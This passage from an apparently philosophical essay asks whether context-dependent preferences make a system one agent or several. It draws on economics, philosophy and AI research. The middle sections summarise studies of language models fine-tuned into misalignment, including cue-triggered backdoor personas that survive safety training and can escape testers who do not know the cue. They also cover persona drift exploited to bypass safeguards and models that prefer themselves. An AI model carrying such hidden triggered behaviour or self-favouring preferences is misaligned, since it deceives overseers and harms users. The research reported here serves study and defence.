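where q_c is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all the countries. The pollution levels come from an equilibrium in which every citizen is a player.

The interventions reduce citizens' values of a, as taxes or advocacy might. The simpler model replaces the citizens with five agents, one for each country, each with a utility function of the same form. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, and tested it on 500 more. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels that occur without intervention.

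| | VCG | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Average error, one agent per country | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Change in error | −95.0% | −88.6% | +9.3% |

Under VCG voting, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, payments make it best for citizens to report their preferences honestly, and each country then maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. That sum has exactly the form of the country's assumed utility function, so the one-agent model had to be right, and the remaining error comes from estimation. Median voting gives more interesting evidence, because a country choosing its median citizen's preferred level acted very nearly like an agent with this utility function, even though nothing guaranteed that it would.

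The random dictator is the closest of the three to turn-taking. In each country, one citizen drawn at random decides alone. Treating the country as an agent made the predictions worse in this case, but that may be partly because a random draw is hard to predict. The result therefore doesn't rule out that agents who take turns form a single agent.

Suppose half of a country's citizens would set pollution at 2 and the other half at 8, so the average without an intervention is 5. An intervention then lowers everyone's choice by 0.5, to 1.5 or 7.5. A model that has learned this effect perfectly, but has no information about which citizen will be drawn, predicts the new average of 4.5, which is always wrong by 3. The baseline still predicts 5, which is wrong by 3.5 half the time and by 2.5 the other half. Its average error is also 3, so this measure shows no improvement from knowing the intervention's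 effect perfectly.

In the simulation, the random draw of a dictator seems to matter far more than the interventions. The baseline's error was about 1.25 under the other voting rules and 4.645 with random dictators. The network had about 260,000 adjustable weights and only 1,000 examples, so it could easily have learned chance patterns in who was drawn, which would make it less accurate than the baseline.

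Jørgensen and colleagues also had to estimate how strongly each country responds to total pollution. Under the other rules, they could compare a country's pollution with the total. With random dictators, a draw that raises a country's pollution also raises the total, which distorts the comparison, so they used the average of the citizens' own figures instead to give the model a better chance.

Most importantly, the model had no information about who the dictators were. Each dictator has a utility function of exactly the assumed form, so once we know the draw, a country acts just like an agent with its dictator's utility. We could describe the country as one agent whose utility depends on context, where the context is which dictator was drawn. The experiment shows that one fixed utility per country, fitted with this method, predicts turn-taking badly. It doesn't test the one-agent description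 that competes with ours, which includes the context as an input, such as the time in the drinks system.

### What the experimenter may touch

The choice of variables can change which parts of a system count as agents. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer's blueprint, the thermometer made from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision whose goal is correct readings. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, and the goal if we leave out the readings. They accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame we use to model the system. Each answer is reasonable for its own question, but we must decide what to include before we can use the procedure to count agents.

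*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects more sharply that the procedure may find an agent in a model with mechanism variables and none in essentially the same model without them. The procedure also assumes that some variables represent utilities, so the experimenter must include the right ones before looking for agents. The paper proposes a measure that works in ordinary causal models and gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no. This removes one arbitrary choice, but a high score doesn't show whether a system's goals belong to one agent or two.

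Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately put few limits on how to translate interventions between models, arguing that any further limits should depend on what the model is for. Their definition also allows some interventions, such as freezing the critic, to have no translation. This flexibility is useful for prediction, because a model of a country needn't cover brain surgery on its voters. It is less helpful for counting agents, because someone may be able to get the answer they want by excluding the interventions that count against it.

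The number of agents we find also depends on what we let adapt. Most trained AI systems stop learning once their training ends. Kenton and colleagues say that such a system is generally not an agent by their definition, because it won't respond if its actions start to have different consequences, but that the system together with its training process is one. Suppose a developer trains the drinks system to do well over the whole day and then fixes its rules. If we change the night-time payoffs without retraining it, its noon behaviour stays the same, and neither Day nor Night is an agent. If we let the developer retrain it, its noon behaviour adapts to the night-time payoffs, and there is one agent. But if the developer trains the noon rule only on daytime payoffs and the midnight rule only on night-time payoffs, retraining gives us two agents. All three systems could have the same rules before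 we intervene.

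## Evidence from trained neural networks

How a developer trains the drinks system can affect how many agents we find in it, even if its behaviour stays the same. Researchers can explore this in trained neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of calculations. Training adjusts the numbers that govern those calculations. Researchers can put a network in any context, change the intermediate results of its calculations (its activations), or retrain it in one context and see what it does in others.

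### A network that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner fork at some square. They predicted which way the network would go with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances, namely the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the distance from the fork to the cheese along the path. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. The distances explain only part of the network's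 behaviour, since using them eliminates fewer than half of the wrong guesses. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

Mini and colleagues then examined the network's activations about halfway through its calculations, which are arranged in 128 grids called channels. Eleven of these channels seemed to mark where the cheese was. To check, the researchers replaced the activations in those 11 channels with those from another maze. The network's most likely move where the routes split changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

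Changing one activation out of 32,768 could redirect the network. Setting a single point in channel 55 to a high value often sent it to the matching part of the maze. This didn't work for every destination, and editing all 11 channels was only slightly better. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network probably tracks the cheese in other ways too.

Finding where the network records the cheese's location does not show that it contains a Cheese agent and a Corner agent, because a single agent would need that record too. A single agent might value reaching the cheese at 10 minus its distance in squares and reaching the corner at 4, so that it goes to the cheese when the cheese is less than 6 squares away. Alternatively, there could be two agents, with a switching rule that puts the Cheese agent in charge at distances below 6. If we change the record from 9 squares away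 to 3, the network heads for the false location under either description.

The network's record of the cheese's location also seems to affect whether it pursues the cheese. In examples from Mini and colleagues, copying in activations from a maze with cheese near the usual corner sent the network to that false location, while copying them from a maze with cheese far from the corner made it ignore the cheese. These results fit either a single agent that uses the record to compare its options or a switching rule that uses it to choose an agent.

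Editing the network's record of where the cheese is resembles misleading someone about its location more than changing how much they want it. Finding and editing the value of cheese would be closer to a mechanism intervention, but it still wouldn't show whether there is one agent or two. If we raised that value from 10 to 12, the single agent would go to the cheese at distances below 8, and so would two agents with a new threshold in their switching rule.

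### What spreads from one context to another

Developers often fine-tune language models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. This allows a different kind of intervention, because the examples can all come from a single context.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then also gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65 per cent when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

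Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect without flawed code, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into about two million features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning.

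One feature, named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model examined. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar control in four models whose parameters are public. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and steering could also bring misaligned models nearly back to normal.

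These experiments are good evidence that the model uses some of the same mechanisms in many contexts, but they don't show that it has the same goal in all of them. For example, the drinks system could use the same bitterness sensor by day and at night but value its reading differently.

| Sensor reading | Value by day | Value at night |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | 0 |
| Mild | 1 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 1 |

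If the sensor reads coffee as strongly bitter, tea as mildly bitter and water as not bitter, the result is our original Day and Night columns. The developer then retrains the system, only by day, to take tea instead of coffee, and training does this by swapping the sensor's readings for coffee and tea. At night the system now ranks coffee first, water second and tea last. Daytime training changed what the system drinks at night only because Day and Night share a sensor. The two still value bitterness differently, and we can still describe them as two agents or as one agent with a context-dependent utility.

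### What stays behind a trigger

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour in only some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues mixed harmful examples with ordinary ones, or gave an innocent reason for the harmful ones, then tested the models with and without a cue from the training data.

| Fine-tuning | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without cue | Misaligned answers with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 90% flawed code, 10% ordinary chat | Answer as a piece of Python code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
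| GPT-4.1 on the same mixture | Answer as a piece of Python code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 on flawed code requested for teaching | A teaching purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o on 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes without fish | "Bored on a fishing trip" instead of "a road trip" | 0% | 8.7% |

The last row is for a single question, while the others are averages over eight.

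Further training on good examples can leave some of this behaviour in place. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment in their tests. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, it looked aligned only on ordinary questions. With the coding cue, 0.41 per cent of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. Testers who didn't know the cue would probably miss the remaining misalignment.

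Training can give a model a second character that appears when a prompt uses a particular format. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, along with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in the same unusual format. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training, and the resulting models claimed to be Hitler 31 per cent of the time when asked for their name in this format. Without the format, the models behaved normally.

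Dubiński and colleagues then tried to prevent this by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example. The instruction presents the odd answers as role-play, which should make the model less likely to generalise from them. This worked in nine out of ten training runs when the test left the instruction out, but when the test included it, the models from those runs claimed to be Hitler almost every time. Some did so even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

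This looks like a switch that controls more than one narrow habit. A cue about fish or code can bring out bad advice on many subjects, so Dubiński and colleagues describe the models as having different personas in different contexts. These rates fit equally well whether we treat each persona as a separate agent bound to its context or treat the model as one agent whose utility depends on the cue.

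The oddness of the cues may be a better argument for two agents, but like the argument about the colour of the ink on the menu, it assumes that any agents involved are rational. A request to write in Python is no reason to recommend a crime, so a single rational agent wouldn't change its preferences because of it. We have little reason to assume rationality here, because fine-tuning rewards a model for reproducing its examples, whether or not the patterns it learns make sense as reasons.

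### Where the Assistant ends

Even an ordinary chatbot plays a character, usually a helpful assistant its developers trained it to imitate. Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil and flattery, and used them to predict and change its behaviour. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*.

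Researchers had three models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, including consultants, jesters and ghosts, and averaged the activations for each character. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the default Assistant. This gave a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, that measures how close a model is to its default character. Pushing activations away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt another identity completely. One model, asked to act as a debugger, normally gave its own name, Qwen, but after the push it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience.

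Models also drift along this axis even when no one is trying to move them. They stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted well where the next answer would fall on the axis, but poorly how far it would be from the previous answer. Viewed as a switching rule, this drift seems to depend mainly on the latest message.

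Lu and colleagues limited the drift by raising activations along the axis to a set minimum whenever they fell below it. This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that used personas to get round a model's safeguards, without lowering the models' overall scores on four tests of ability.

Gradual drift makes agents hard to count. There is no obvious point where another agent replaces the Assistant, so we would have to choose a boundary or posit a new agent for every position. A single agent whose preferences change gradually is simpler to describe, like our drinks system at dusk. However, the axis doesn't directly measure preferences. Lu and colleagues found that a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel, though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

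### A table of utilities for seven personas

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, measured preferences much more directly. They repeatedly let the open model Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to do, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story. They did this for the default Assistant and for six personas described in prompts, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character. They then fitted a separate utility function to each persona's choices. The result is a much larger version of our drinks table, with 6,000 tasks as rows and seven personas as columns.

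The columns differ a lot. The correlation between the Assistant's utilities and the evil persona's was −0.15, compared with −0.5 between our Day and Night columns. Most of the other personas were modestly similar to one another.

Gilg and colleagues then used a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to find a direction in the activations that predicts the Assistant's utilities. The probe's predictions had a weak positive correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities, accounting for only about 6 per cent of their variation. The correlation should have been negative if the direction recorded only what the Assistant likes. The probe also predicted each of the other five personas' utilities better than the Assistant's own utilities did.

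Changing the activations gave stronger evidence. When Gilg and colleagues pushed one task's activations along the direction and the other's against it, they could move a persona's chance of choosing the first task from about 5 to 95 per cent. They could also make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one. This suggests that the direction doesn't just make the model follow its persona prompt. With open-ended prompts, the same push could make the evil persona more evil.

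The shared direction is like a scoreboard. If the drinks system has a single board showing how good each drink is right now, coffee scores highest by day and tea scores highest at night. Someone who learned to read the board by day could use it to predict what the system will drink at night, and changing the scores would change its choices at any hour. But the board could belong to one agent that sets the scores according to the time, or to two agents that take turns using it.

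Finding that values are stored separately wouldn't settle the question either, because one agent could store its day and night values in different places. Gilg and colleagues may have found something like this in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. They fine-tuned it to be a sadist, and a probe trained on either the sadist or the Assistant predicted almost nothing about the other. But in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the default model did carry over to characters that other researchers had created by fine-tuning. It isn't clear whether the difference comes from the size of the model, the training or the characters.

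Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences that a single underlying agent would bring to every persona it plays. When a probe trained on one persona mispredicted another's choices, its errors leaned towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on, with no extra bias towards the Assistant's. This is some evidence against an underlying agent whose own preferences influence every persona's choices, but much weaker evidence against one that plays each persona well enough to hide its own preferences.

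Like our Day and Night columns, the seven columns have no common scale. Comparing how far apart two tasks are along the shared direction under different personas wouldn't give us one, because a bigger gap might only mean that the network records values in bigger numbers under that persona. We couldn't infer from the gap what one persona would give up for another.

Other studies have found preferences that persist across prompts. *More Than Just Style* (2026) tested models trained to have one personality type by prompting them to show the opposite type. The effect of the training persisted in 73.9 per cent of 138 comparisons and was reversed in the rest. In one task, models with a "Thinking" prompt chose between machines. The base model picked one kind 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 66.3 per cent for a version trained to be "Feeling".

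*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports several experiments in which models preferred themselves whether or not their instructions gave them a role. In its main experiments, though, they did so strongly only when told their true name. We would expect such persistent preferences from one agent, but also from several agents with the same training, just as siblings may share tastes.

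### Fitting one utility to a whole model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted one utility function to each model instead of one to each persona. They gave 23 models pairs of statements, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which statement each model would prefer to be true. Larger models had more definite preferences and fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, so a single utility function described their answers well.

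Gilg and colleagues cite a warning by Ariba Khan and colleagues that the format of the questions substantially affects what these methods measure. But adding "You are a helpful assistant" to Gilg and colleagues' questions hardly changed the utilities, which had a correlation of 0.975 with the originals on a sample of 200 tasks.

Mazeika and colleagues dealt with order effects by asking each question with the options in both orders and combining the answers. This is sensible if order is just a nuisance, but combining answers from different contexts can also hide several agents. Suppose an observer offers our drinks system pairs of drinks, half by day and half at night, and doesn't record the time. In the combined record, tea always beats water, while coffee beats each of the others half the time.

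The model that Mazeika and colleagues use gives each option x an average utility μ_x and a spread σ_x. At every choice, it draws a new utility for each option from a bell curve and picks the higher. The chance of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. We can give tea an average of 1 and water an average of 0, each with a spread of 0.1, and coffee an average of 0.5 with a spread of 100. Tea then beats water more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Coffee beats tea 49.8 per cent of the time and water 50.2 per cent. One agent with a wildly fluctuating taste for coffee therefore fits the choices of Day and Night almost perfectly.

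Larger models showed definite preferences when Mazeika and colleagues combined different versions of the questions. This is some evidence that the models don't switch between those versions, because switching would tend to produce even splits like the one for coffee. These preferences don't rule out other utilities under other personas, such as those Gilg and colleagues measured.

Mazeika and colleagues also estimate exchange rates, but between goods rather than contexts. They fit a curve to how much a model values different quantities of each good, then calculate which quantities it values equally. For example, they estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. These rates are like the number of cups of tea worth one cup of coffee at noon, which doesn't tell us how much Day would give up for Night.

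Their questions about money over time come closer. Models chose between $1,000 now and a different amount up to 60 months later, and larger models tended to be more impatient over short delays than over long ones. But as with Halevy's students, we would have to ask a model again later to find out whether it keeps to its plans.

In the study's closest test to a choice across contexts, the model considers a change to its own preferences. Given two outcomes, of which it prefers the first, it ranks a future in which it would prefer the second against other outcomes. Larger models tended to be more averse to futures in which stronger preferences were reversed. This is a bit like asking Day how it feels about becoming Night, without asking Night the same question or finding out what either would give up for the other.

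None of these studies ran a cross-context trade-off test, such as the one with two refused offers. Gilg and colleagues' utilities would be a good starting point, because that test doesn't need a common scale. Researchers could ask the mathematician persona to accept a slightly worse task so that the slacker gets a much better one in a later conversation, and then make the slacker the reverse offer. They would have to carry out the choices and make sure the model understood this. They would also need to choose personas carefully. The strategist's prompt, for example, expresses contempt for helping others, so a refusal might show only that the model had followed its instructions.

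## Whether there is a fact when no choice can tell

Suppose researchers made the mathematician and the slacker these offers, ran every other test, and found that both descriptions still fitted. This could happen if the two personas kept to an agreement with fixed weights. It would also happen with the original drinks system, whose choices in one context never affect the other. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether anything would be left to discover.

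### A difference in words

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would probably have said that if no choice can tell one agent from several, there is no fact about which it is. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argues that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent, and that nothing more is needed. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will act accordingly. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he accepts that two quite different sets of beliefs and desires might describe the same person equally well, and that no deeper fact would make one of them correct.

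Dennett also compared a self to a centre of gravity, which helps us predict how an object will behave but isn't one of its parts. We can extend the comparison to two selves. Suppose a light 4-metre bar has a 3-kilogram weight at one end and a 1-kilogram weight at the other. To predict how it will tip on a support, we can use two centres of gravity, one in each weight, or a single centre for all 4 kilograms, 1 metre from the heavier end. Both methods give the same answer wherever we put the support, and it would be odd to ask how many centres the bar really has.

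Economists who define a preference as a pattern of choice reach this conclusion more directly, though they can still talk about a person's later selves. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (2005) gives conditions on preferences that identify Strotz's model, in which a planner allows for the different tastes of later selves. The model can break down when there are infinitely many choices, so the paper replaces it with an approximation. No data could distinguish the two, so someone who thinks of later selves as shorthand for a pattern of choices has no reason to object to the replacement.

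But descriptions that fit everything observed so far may predict different behaviour in a new situation, as they might for the drinks system at dusk. Suppose someone has $60 for three months and spends $30, then $20, then $10. This could be one agent who values spending by its logarithm and gives the months weights of 3, 2 and 1, since such an agent divides money in proportion to the weights. Or it could be three agents, one for each month, who also value spending by its logarithm but each give their own month a weight of 1 and any later month ½. The first of these agents spends $30 and would like the others to spend $15 each. The second then divides the remaining $30 in the ratio of 1 to ½, spending $20 and leaving $10. If a bank had offered in the first month to fix the later payments at $15 each, the single agent would have refused and the first of the three agents would have accepted.

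A defender of the verbal answer can reply that these descriptions were never equivalent, because they predict different choices in some possible situation. Such differences can be hard to find. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which a person whose tastes change would never revise their plan, and a single unchanging utility function would also fit that plan.

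The reply is correct, but it makes the verbal answer much harder to apply, since nobody observes every possible choice. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, reports the philosopher Daniel Hausman's point that choices don't reveal preferences among unavailable options. To claim that two descriptions differ only in words, we need to know how the system would respond to offers nobody has made. We rarely know this about a person or a trained network, but we know it about the original drinks system because we made it up. The verbal answer seems right for that system, to the extent that we care only about prediction.

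### Stable tastes and changing circumstances

We might accept that both descriptions fit and still treat one agent with fixed tastes as the default. Stigler and Becker recommend this for economics in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They complain that economists who explain a change in behaviour by a change in tastes have stopped looking for an explanation. In their theory, people want things such as the enjoyment of music, which they produce from goods, time and skill. Listening to music makes people better at appreciating it, so the same enjoyment takes less time to produce. Someone can therefore enjoy more music every year without any change in taste.

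With heroin the effect is reversed. Suppose a dose at first produces 4 units of euphoria, and a user who wants 20 units takes 5 doses. After long use a dose produces only 2 units, so each unit costs twice as much. The user then settles for 16 units, which takes 8 doses. Use has risen and euphoria has fallen, although the user would want as much euphoria at any given price as before. If the user had been more sensitive to price and settled for 8 units, use would have fallen to 4 doses. Stigler and Becker therefore think that heroin addiction results from users' low sensitivity to its price, rather than causing it. They predict that a tax will reduce addicts' use of a harmful good only slightly, but will have a relatively large effect on their use of a beneficial one, such as music.

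We can describe the drinks system in the same way, as one agent with a single, unchanging desire. Suppose it only ever wants comfort, and coffee produces 2 units of comfort by day and none at night. If we fill in the figures for tea and water, we get the Day and Night table again, but the numbers now measure how much comfort each drink produces.

The economist Tyler Cowen objected in 1989 that this method may be just as arbitrary as assuming that tastes have changed. In a passage that Jacobs quotes, Cowen argues that it makes little difference whether listening to music changes a person's taste for it or how well it relaxes them. Joel Sobel adds that the modeller can freely choose what people ultimately want, what skills they have and how those skills work. Jacobs concludes that this makes the theory practically impossible to refute, and that whether preferences are stable is strictly a "matter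 of definition". Whenever behaviour changes, we can find or assume something else that changed and make utility depend on it, as we did with the context k in U(x, k).

Stigler and Becker argue that their approach is more than a change of language because it makes different predictions. But the prediction about taxes comes from assumptions about how doses produce euphoria and how users respond to the price of euphoria. If we kept those assumptions and said that the user's taste for heroin had changed, we would predict the same response to the tax. The advice to look for changed circumstances first is still good, because it often leads to something we can measure. Stigler and Becker call their hypothesis trivial, because economists need only apply their usual logic as widely as possible, but also demanding, because they should not leave difficult cases to other sciences.

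Karni and Schmeidler's 1990 model of fashion illustrates how a change in circumstances can explain a change in behaviour. As Fearon describes it in *Chunky Shoes* (1998), upper-class people want to dress like one another and unlike the lower class, while lower-class people want to wear whatever is most popular. Under some conditions, the lower class chases the upper class from one style to the next. If we recorded only one upper-class shopper's shoes, we would see a switch from thick heels to thin ones and might infer that a new agent had taken over. If we also recorded what everyone else was wearing, we could see that the shopper's aims had never changed, and perhaps predict the next switch.

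Fearon objects that this explanation works only if people can tell who is upper class without looking at their clothes, and he thinks clothes are often what make someone "cool" in the first place. Similarly, a switching rule works only if we can tell which agent is in charge without looking at the choice. "Night is in charge" explains nothing if our only evidence for it is that the system chose tea. Independent evidence, when we have it, helps the one-agent and several-agent descriptions equally. We could predict the shopper's shoes just as well by imagining one agent for each style, with a rule that puts a new agent in charge whenever the lower class copies the old agent's style.

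Some critics thought that Stigler and Becker's theory portrayed addicts as too contented. Gordon Winston, Thomas Schelling and George Akerlof argued that addicts have a permanent conflict between their short-term and long-term interests, and that this is why some agree to hospital treatment. Becker replied in 1992 that people can make the best choice given what they know and still regret it, because they couldn't have known how strong the addiction would become. As in the experiments on planning, people's reactions to bad news can look like a conflict between selves.

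Even stable tastes wouldn't establish that there is only one agent. Stigler and Becker propose that tastes are much the same in all people and at all times, but they don't conclude that everyone is the same agent. Day and Night could both want only comfort and still be two agents, each wanting its own comfort.

### What is inside

If a preference is a real state inside the system, two systems could make the same choices and have different preferences. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend this view of preferences, which they call mentalism. They compare preferences to electrons, which scientists also can't observe directly but treat as real because they explain what we do observe. Behaviourists think that talk of preferences only redescribes behaviour. Dietrich and List also reject the radical view that economists should explain behaviour in terms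 of brain processes, so the facts that matter to them are about what a system believes and wants, not about its cells or circuits.

The account of reasons in which Pauline and Coco each rank bundles of properties suggests what a hidden fact about preferences might be. Suppose the system only ever considers whether a drink is stimulating. If it chooses coffee over water by day and water over coffee at night, no single ranking fits both choices, because it ranks stimulating drinks above others by day and below them at night.

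Now suppose a second system also considers whether a drink will keep it awake past its bedtime. It ranks stimulating drinks that won't keep it awake first, drinks that aren't stimulating second, and stimulating drinks that will keep it awake last. Both systems choose coffee by day and water at night, but only the second uses the same ranking day and night. The first might still be one agent that reverses its ranking every evening, so a mentalist would need a further reason to count it as two.

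*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes another difference that choices may not reveal. Psychologists distinguish a preference, which compares options, from a desire, which is for a single thing. The system might prefer tea to coffee at night because its desire for tea has grown or because its desire for coffee has faded. If we could measure the strength of its desires at noon and at midnight on the same scale, we might be able to compare the Day and Night columns without offering any trades between them. This wouldn't show that the system is one agent, because we might also be able to measure two people's desires on one scale.

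*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that when mentalists define a mental state by its function, meaning its causes and effects, their hypotheses amount to claims about how a system would respond to different inputs, so there is no sharp line between mentalism and behaviourism. The two drinks systems seem to support this argument. If we moved bedtime to the early afternoon, the system that considers bedtime would stop taking coffee at noon, and the other would not. A mentalist could answer that the steps between input and output matter as well. Two calculators may give the same answer to every sum, although one works it out and the other looks it up in a table. But then we need to know which steps affect the number of agents.

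How a system developed might give us a clue. A committee whose members all have vetoes, like the friends with the pizza, never pays to end up back where it started, because it makes only trades that all its members want. Evolution could therefore change the members' preferences one at a time without making the committee wasteful. Such changes would more easily make most other designs wasteful, so a creature that behaves like a committee may well have a committee inside. Agents that take turns, however, can waste money by reversing each other's trades. If Day pays $1 to swap tea for coffee and Night pays $1 to swap it back, the system loses $2 a day. Evolution would tend to remove one of the two, or make them cooperate, unless they never had a chance to undo each other's choices.

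Even if we knew exactly how the system worked, the number of agents would depend on what we decided to treat as a separate part, as with the actor and the critic. Suppose an engineer puts the Day column on one chip and the Night column on another, with a clock that turns on one chip at a time. This looks like two agents. In a second version, the chips share the circuit that compares the numbers. In a third, both columns are on one chip that reads only the column for the current hour. The third version looks more like one agent with a table, but all three make the same choices, and it is hard to say at which step two agents became one.

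These differences in design still help us predict what happens when a part breaks. If the Night chip in the first version breaks, the system loses its night preferences but keeps its day preferences. If the shared circuit in the second version breaks, it loses both. We can make these predictions whether or not we call the chips agents.

### A commitment to unity

The philosopher Carol Rovane argues in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998) that an agent exists where there is a commitment to overall rational unity. This is a commitment to resolve conflicts within a set of thoughts, weigh all those thoughts together and act on the result. Such commitments come from projects that require them. An agent's boundaries therefore needn't match those of a human body. Several people with a joint project may form one agent, and one body may contain several agents if it contains several separate commitments to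 rational unity.

Rovane can distinguish an inconsistent agent from several agents, because someone can have a commitment and fail to live up to it. Suppose the drinks system pays $1 at noon to have coffee delivered at midnight, then pays $1 at midnight to exchange the coffee for tea. We then show it both receipts. If it is a single agent with a commitment to unity, it has wasted $2 and has a reason to settle on one order. If Day and Night are separate agents, Day has made no mistake but has learned that Night interferes with its orders, and it may look for a shop that doesn't allow exchanges.

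How the system behaves next is useful evidence, but it isn't conclusive. An inconsistent agent may be too forgetful to change, and Day and Night may agree on one order to save money. Rovane would still ask whether they now weighed everything from a shared point of view or had only made a contract that each keeps for its own ends. If they had come to share a point of view, they would have become one agent, and tests that no longer found two would be correct.

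The original drinks system has no commitments. It consists of a table and a clock, and showing it receipts changes nothing. By Rovane's standard it is neither one agent nor two, and that may be the best answer for something so simple. Her standard is more useful for a system that can notice a conflict and treat it as a problem.

One objection is that Rovane assumes the agent she wants to define, because a commitment needs someone to make it. She can answer that the commitment is one of the thoughts that make up the agent, so no earlier agent has to make it. It is harder to explain how we would find the commitment. If it always affects how a system responds to conflicts, suitable choices could reveal it after all. If it doesn't, we have to look for it inside the system and need some way to recognise it there.

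### Whose preferences count

People have to choose for their future selves without settling any of this. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses someone who must decide whether to become a police officer or a conservation officer, knowing that either job will change what she values. Pettigrew argues that she should choose the option with the highest weighted average of her past, present and future selves' utilities, rather than look for one utility function that stays the same throughout and explain the changes by her circumstances, much as Stigler and Becker would.

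The two methods can lead to different decisions about what the system should drink at midnight. If it has a single utility function, in which the value of each drink depends only on the time, it should have tea. If we instead combine Day's and Night's utilities, giving Day a weight of w and Night 1 − w, coffee at midnight is worth 2w and tea is worth w + 2(1 − w), or 2 − w. Coffee is therefore better if w is above ⅔.

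The number of agents we count can affect how much weight the preferences in each context get. Suppose day lasts 18 hours and night 6, and we give every agent the same weight. Counting one agent for each context gives the day and night preferences equal weight, while counting one for each hour gives the day preferences three times as much weight as the night ones.

| How we count | Day's total weight | Coffee at midnight | Tea at midnight |
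|---|---|---|---|
| One Day agent, one Night agent | ½ | 1 | 1.5 |
| One agent for each hour | ¾ | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The system makes the same choices either way, but tea wins if there are two agents and coffee wins if there are 24. Pettigrew doesn't require equal weights, so he can avoid this result, but then he needs some other basis for the weights. We also can't leave the weights to whoever is in charge when we ask, since Day could give itself all the weight at noon and Night could do the same at midnight.

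The averages also depend on how the two columns are scaled relative to each other. If we divide the Night column by 4 and give Day and Night equal weights, coffee at midnight still averages 1 but tea averages only 0.75, so coffee ranks higher. Pettigrew recognises that he has to compare the utilities of different selves, and suggests looking for a difference between two outcomes that matters equally to both. For example, if losing the kettle would be equally bad for Day and Night, we could use that loss to put their utilities on the same scale. But we can't learn whether it would be equally bad for both from choices made within contexts.

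The economist Amartya Sen suggested that people may also have higher-order preferences, which rank their own preference orderings. A person might wish they cared less about money. If the drinks system preferred its night-time ordering whenever we asked, that would be a good reason to give that ordering more weight, but Day and Night might each prefer their own ordering.

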